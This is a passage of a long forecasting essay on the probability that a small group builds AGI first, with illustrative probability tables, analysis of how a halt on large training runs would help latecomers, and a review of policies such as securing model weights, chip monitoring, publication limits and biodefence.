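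A commenter on the essay rejects this kind of reasoning altogether. He says anyone can find a pattern in history by choosing the right technology, measure and period. He recommends looking at physical limits instead. Measurements of atomic masses in the early 20th century showed how much energy a nuclear weapon might release, which no study of earlier explosives could have done. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power is the same sort of evidence for AGI. It suggests what might be possible, but can't be used to predict who will achieve it.

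### Why discoveries resist prediction

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable. In 1957 he argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will know in future. He reasoned that anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later gave the example of the wheel. To predict its invention, a person would have to describe a wheel, and so would already have invented it.

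Even inventors often can't see what is coming. Wilbur Wright admitted that in 1901, two years before the brothers flew, he had told Orville that people wouldn't fly for fifty years.

Popper's argument applies only to the content of a discovery. People can sometimes foresee a discovery's effects. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, which Szilard read the year before he thought of the chain reaction, but Wells didn't know how such a bomb would work. Similarly, a forecaster can say that someone will probably build AGI in the 2030s without knowing how.

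Predicting who will build AGI first is hard without knowing how it will be built. If the missing idea comes from neuroscience, a university laboratory may find it. If it is a mathematical trick, a student might find it. If it emerges from thousands of expensive experiments, whoever finds it will almost certainly work for a large company. A forecaster who doesn't know what the idea is has to allow for all of these possibilities, and reasonable people can assign them very different probabilities.

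### What forecasters can still predict

Forecasters can predict the conditions around a discovery better than the discovery itself. They can estimate what a training run of a given size will cost, how many organisations could pay for it and how far open-weight models trail closed ones. These forecasts can also be wrong, as were those that expected chip rents to fall in 2026, but usually only by a factor of two or so. Guesses about how much computing power an undiscovered method needs differ by a factor of thousands.

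Forecasters can also ask how often newcomers catch up. Metaculus' *Before 2030, how many new AI labs will be leading labs* (2024) covers laboratories that reach the front within two years of their founding. By June 2026, its 41 forecasters gave a 49.8% chance to none or one and 32.9% to two or three, which puts the chance of at least two at about even. xAI, for example, was founded in 2023 and took about two years and billions of dollars to complete what was then the largest known training run.

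## How should the small-group route be weighed?

Someone who doubts that AGI can be built cheaply might put the chance that a small group builds it first with a new method at about 0.5%, while someone who mostly agrees with Byrnes might put it at about 21%. Both can defend their arithmetic, and most of the difference comes from a single assumption.

### Multiplying three probabilities

For a small group to be first with a new method, a cheap method has to exist and somebody has to find it before current methods reach AGI. The finder has to be a small group. Then the group has to finish before a larger organisation copies the idea and overtakes it. The chance of all this is

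$$P = p_{\text{method}} \times p_{\text{group}} \times p_{\text{finish}}$$

Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. So $p_{\text{group}}$ is the chance that the finder is a small group, given that somebody finds a cheap method in time.

| | Sceptic | Close to Byrnes's view |
|---|---|---|
| $p_{\text{method}}$: somebody finds a cheap method in time | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| $p_{\text{group}}$: the finder is a small group | 0.3 | 0.5 |
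| $p_{\text{finish}}$: the group finishes before anyone larger | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Result | 0.45% | 21% |

These inputs are illustrations, and Byrnes hasn't endorsed the right-hand column. Anyone who dislikes a number can replace it and multiply again.

The results differ by a factor of 47. $p_{\text{method}}$ contributes a factor of 14, and the other two inputs together contribute only 3.3. If the sceptic accepted only Byrnes's view of the method, the answer would rise from 0.45% to 6.3%. Accepting only his other two inputs would raise it to 1.5%. So whether a cheap method exists matters much more than whether small teams are more inventive than laboratories.

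An undecided reader should average the two answers rather than the inputs. With 20% confidence in Byrnes's picture and 80% in the sceptic's, the average is about 4.6%. Averaging each input first and then multiplying gives only 2.2%, which is too low because the high inputs tend to be right or wrong together. As long as the sceptic's figure is this small, the average is roughly 21% times the reader's confidence in Byrnes's picture.

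These figures cover all small groups, whether or not they are secretive. If one in ten of the small groups that find the method hide their existence, the figures for secretive groups are 0.045% and 2.1%. A hidden group is harder to copy, so its $p_{\text{finish}}$ should be higher, but even if it were certain to finish, the figures would be only 0.15% and 3.5%.

### Starting from somebody else's model

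A small group could also add a cheap last step to a model that it downloads, rents or steals. Suppose the sceptic gives a 10% chance that an available model is only a cheap step away from AGI and, if so, a 1% chance that a small group takes that step before the laboratories, which have better models and more researchers. The chance of both is 0.1%. For a stolen model, the sceptic might give a 2% chance that a small group steals one just short of AGI and a 2% chance that it then finds the last step before the owner does, which gives 0.04%.

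Someone who expects the last step to be a cheap addition to language models would choose higher numbers, perhaps 30% and 5% for an available model and 5% and 10% for a stolen one. Only one group can be first, so the probabilities of the routes can be added together.

| Route | Sceptic | Close to Byrnes's view | Expects a cheap last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.45% | 21% | 0.45% |
| Adding to an available model | 0.1% | Near 0 | 1.5% |
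| Adding to a stolen model | 0.04% | Near 0 | 0.5% |
| Total | 0.6% | 21% | 2.5% |

The zeros in the middle column reflect Byrnes's view that no addition will turn a language model into AGI. Taking the highest number in every row would mean assuming both that he is right about language models and that he is wrong. The table leaves out groups that steal or download a finished AGI, because they obtain it without developing it.

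### What would move the estimate

The value of $p_{\text{method}}$ depends on a race between two kinds of research. Let $e$ be the chance that a cheap method exists, $N$ the average number of years until somebody would find it, and $L$ the average number of years until current methods reach AGI. If each breakthrough is equally likely to come in any year until it happens, then

$$p_{\text{method}} = e \times \frac{L}{L + N}$$

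The sceptic's 0.05 could come from $e = 0.2$, $N = 30$ and $L = 10$. For the Byrnes-like view, $e = 0.9$, $N = 15$ and $L = 50$ give 0.69. The value of $N$ is the midpoint of Byrnes's guess of 5 to 25 years. Setting $L$ at 50 years is generous to language models, since he doesn't expect them to reach AGI at all.

| Change | Sceptic | Close to Byrnes's view |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45% | 21% |
| Current methods arrive three times as fast | 0.18% | 14% |
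| A long plateau: they take five times as long | 1.1% | 25% |
| A ten-year halt on large training runs | 0.8% | 24% |

For the sceptic, a long plateau makes a small group's success six times as likely as rapid progress does. The Byrnes-like estimate changes much less, because it already assumes that language models probably won't reach AGI first. The halt row assumes that the search for a cheap method continues at the usual speed during the ten-year halt, and that the race then resumes. It keeps $p_{\text{group}}$ and $p_{\text{finish}}$ unchanged, although a halt would probably raise $p_{\text{finish}}$ by making it harder for the laboratories to overtake anyone.

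A constant yearly chance is a crude assumption. Cheaper chips should speed up the search for a new method, while a plateau might deter the investors who fund some of that search.

Loosening the definition of AGI usually lowers a small group's chance of being first. If GPT-6 Astra already qualifies, that chance is zero. If the definition is set slightly beyond today's systems, the laboratories would reach it sooner, just as they would if frontier progress were faster. But a definition that accepts a rough first version, as the first laser was, would help small groups by raising $p_{\text{finish}}$.

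### Does AGI need a single builder?

All this arithmetic rests on the assumption that one organisation will build AGI. The 2025 essay *agi will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* calls that view misleading. It argues that even a laboratory with a clear lead would have to keep raising money, renting or building data centres and persuading customers to pay, so its investors and suppliers would influence what it did. The essay's example is OpenAI in 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days with Microsoft's support.

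This is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory's chief executive could act alone, but it has less to do with who builds AGI. People say Boeing builds aircraft even though other companies make the engines. A commenter on the essay objects that ChatGPT didn't need an ecosystem, only a well-funded startup with good researchers. If Byrnes is right, AGI would depend on outside investors and customers far less than any leading model does today.

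*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) makes the more radical proposal that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. For a financial report, one agent could find company filings, another could extract the figures, a third could analyse them with code, and a coordinator could assemble the result. With enough specialised agents and standard ways for them to communicate, the network might be able to do nearly all intellectual work. Customers would have a reason to build such a network, because a specialised agent is often cheaper than the best general model.

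A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. The researchers propose looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members could solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Such a system could emerge without anyone intending to build AGI, and it would be hard for a forecasting site to decide who built it first.

Small groups might do fairly well in this case. Tomašev and colleagues think the change could be sudden if somebody introduced a much better coordinator. Writing one takes few people and few chips. Johan Land's puzzle-solving system, which combined models from three companies, is a modest example. But the companies that own the models could copy a good coordinator or cut off its access to them. If a reader gives a 20% chance that AGI will have no single builder, every other estimate should shrink by a fifth, so 21% becomes about 17%.

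### Why a halt helps latecomers

A small group normally falls further behind the leaders while it reproduces their old models. If the leaders have to stop developing new ones, the group could catch up and then overtake them.

Suppose AGI needs ten times the effective compute of a $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP training run. At present rates, with compute growing fivefold a year and methods improving threefold, the leaders would get there in less than a year. A group with 1,000 H100s has to make up a factor of about 15,000, which would take it

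$$\frac{\ln 15{,}000}{\ln (3 \times 1.4)} \approx 6.7 \text{ years}$$

if methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.4-fold. It would lose to the leaders by about six years. But if a halt stopped them just before the last step and lasted for seven years, the group could finish first with no secret method at all, provided that nobody caught it.

However, other developers would benefit from an incomplete halt before a small group did. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. A group of ten people with 1,000 chips would have a serious chance only if the halt restrained all of these developers.

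The calculation also assumes that methods keep improving while large training runs are illegal. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), a MIRI researcher estimated how much computing power went into the original experiments behind each of 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and even the transformer would have fallen within it.

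This suggests that a limit on hardware alone wouldn't stop progress. But Barnett counted only published experiments, so he missed failed attempts and whatever the closed laboratories discovered but didn't publish. The median innovation also needs more hardware every year. If that trend continued, it would need about 1,000 H100s in 2028, which is all the hardware the small group has.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a stronger reason to expect a slowdown. It argues that many efficiency gains depend on scale, so they look modest in small experiments and help large developers most. Under a halt, researchers might be unable to tell which ideas were good. If methods improved by 1.3x a year instead of 3x, the group's wait would grow from 6.7 years to about 16. But this evidence concerns language models, and a method that works well on a few chips from the start would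 not have the same problem.

A halt would also make long training runs more sensible. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) uses a simple rule for how long a run can last before one that starts later would overtake it:

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

Here $g_H$, $g_S$ and $g_I$ are the yearly growth rates of chip performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending, each as a natural logarithm. At today's growth rates of 1.37x, 3x and 3.5x a year, the limit is about 4.5 months. If a halt stopped growth in software efficiency and spending but chips kept improving, the limit would rise to about 3.2 years. In that time, 1,000 H100s could do about $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, twice what OpenAI used for GPT-4. A halt would therefore make longer training runs worthwhile, although three years is a long time to keep one secret.

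When a halt ends, the advantage returns to whoever owns the most chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while its computing power keeps growing. The laboratory resumes with more compute, so it passes the later milestones faster than it would have without the pause. According to the same paper, the AI Futures Project has warned that compute left idle under an international agreement could cause very rapid progress once the agreement ended. A small group's best opportunity would therefore come during the halt and might close soon after the halt ends.

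### When many people can build it

The chance that a small group will be first is a poor measure of how much small groups matter. If a laboratory builds AGI in 2030 and a thousand small groups can do the same in 2033, the thousand could easily cause more harm than one group that got there first. Nielsen (2025), a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it confers power and makes other dangerous technologies easier to build. A developer who is years behind could still pose both dangers.

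Bergal (2020), in *AGI in a vulnerable world*, described a future in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anybody can build a safe one. She thought four conditions would make this particularly likely:

- Safe AGI is considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI.
- Software limits progress more than computing power does.
- Individuals' computing power grows quickly, and unsafe AGI is a more straightforward extension of existing techniques than safe AGI is.
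- Organisations can't keep software secret for long, so nobody gets much of a lead.

She was extrapolating from the machine learning of the time, when large organisations made most of the advances and small teams soon reproduced them with far fewer resources. By late 2026 the evidence on her conditions was mixed. Laboratories had stopped publishing their best methods, but other companies were learning from the laboratories' models through distillation. Computing power limited progress more than it had in 2020, and the price of renting chips was rising. The condition about safety is still disputed.

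A commenter on Bergal's post objected that a few people will be able to build AGI before many can, and one of the few probably will. Things would then quickly get much better or much worse, so the world might never reach the stage she described, when many people can build it. The commenter made exceptions for a large stock of idle hardware combined with poor secrecy, and for a ban on AGI research that worked for some time. A halt could create both conditions, because the leaders would hold back while chips and knowledge spread. When the ban failed, many people might be ready to build AGI.

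Another commenter thought most people who could build unsafe AGI would choose not to, because of laws or because they understood the danger. If each capable group has an independent 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one of $n$ groups does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{n}$$

If each group has a 1% chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 10% for ten groups, 63% for a hundred and almost 100% for a thousand. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be capable, so even remarkable restraint wouldn't be enough. And 1% may be too low. One participant had met two people who wanted to build AGI, one of whom had said he was "prepared to walk over bodies" to do it. Two people are hardly a representative sample, but one capable person with that attitude would be enough.

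A third commenter doubted that the first AGI would have much influence if progress was gradual. He imagined one system costing $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly worse ones at $100 million each and a million worse still at $10,000 each. Together, the weaker systems would be more powerful than the best one. By the same reasoning, a small group that built an AGI late would enter a world full of other capable systems, some of which could defend against it. Their success would depend on whether attack is easier than defence. Bergal mentions the bad case, in which somebody builds safe AGI first but it can't protect people from the unsafe ones that follow.

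### What each probability would justify

If small groups have about a 0.5% chance of building AGI first, a government has little reason to adopt burdensome policies because of them alone. Measures that also protect against states, criminals and latecomers would still be worthwhile. If the chance is near 20%, a government might reasonably consider burdensome policies. But a higher probability doesn't strengthen the case for every policy, because some work only if AGI is expensive to build.

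Securing model weights is easy to justify even if the small-group route has a probability of only 0.5%, because the most capable thieves are states and a leak can't be undone. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of only a few chips can run it. A model's owner may also be unable to prove to others that every copy is gone.

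A drawback of tight security is that fewer outsiders can study the systems or compete with their makers. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes this complaint about closed research in general in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). He argues that research isn't open if the best scientists can reach the frontier only by joining a few secretive laboratories. His objection is stronger against refusing to release weights than against protecting weights that a company already keeps private.

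**Monitoring chips** makes most sense for someone who expects large or medium-sized projects to matter. It can catch a laboratory that breaks a halt, and perhaps a group with 1,000 H100s. It would do almost nothing about a group with the ten H100s in Byrnes's scenario, so a reader who moves from the sceptic's view to his has less reason to favour monitoring, even though the small-group risk is over 40 times as large on his view. The range of projects that monitoring can catch also shrinks each year as training methods improve.

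Barnett thinks governments should start early anyway. He classifies the ways they could lose control by how easily they could recover it. Companies' political influence and states' refusal to allow inspections are reversible. Hardware that has spread too widely to track is difficult to recover, and better algorithms are almost impossible to take back. He argues that acting soon would sacrifice relatively little and preserve the option of restraint, even if a government doesn't yet want to use that option.

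Critics of monitoring worry about power. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement they propose could help authoritarian governments, expose sensitive information, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry. They answer that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. That answer will persuade only people who already expect superintelligence fairly soon. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that a related policy, merging the Western projects into one, would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

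Restricting publication is the only one of these measures aimed directly at a cheap new method, so its value depends heavily on $p_{\text{method}}$. At 0.05, it would burden thousands of researchers to stop something that probably won't happen. At 0.7, it deserves serious thought but might not work. Scher and colleagues want restrictions that are as narrow as possible, with exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars, and would extend them to other kinds of AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. But regulators would have to recognise the dangerous idea while it was still an unimpressive experiment on a toy problem. Byrnes himself thinks such rules are so unlikely that discussing them is a waste of time. The United States tried to restrict the export of encryption software in the 1990s, but the software spread anyway and a federal judge ruled that the restrictions violated free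 speech.

Restricting publication could also backfire. It would reduce Bergal's risk of many builders, because fewer people could repeat a discovery. But whoever made the discovery would be more likely to keep the lead, which would raise $p_{\text{finish}}$ for a small group that is already ahead.

Some defences work no matter who built the AI. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, develop vaccines faster, screen orders for synthetic DNA and repair software that hospitals and power stations depend on. These measures are worth taking at any of the probabilities above, because they also help against human attackers and against laboratories whose systems go wrong. They intrude on far fewer people than inspecting computers or censoring research would. But someone has to pay for them years before knowing whether they were needed, and attackers can also use the AI tools that help defenders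 find security holes.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will be enough. They expect at least one dangerous technology, perhaps a biological weapon, to be much cheaper to use than to defend against. Even where defenders eventually have the advantage, attackers may get capable AI before the defenders have finished their repairs. The time available for these repairs depends on the catch-up lag. If AGI comes from an enormous training run, defenders might have one to five years before a group with 1,000 chips can repeat it, and they could use the first AGI to help them prepare. If it comes from a low-compute method that somebody posts online, they might have a few weeks.
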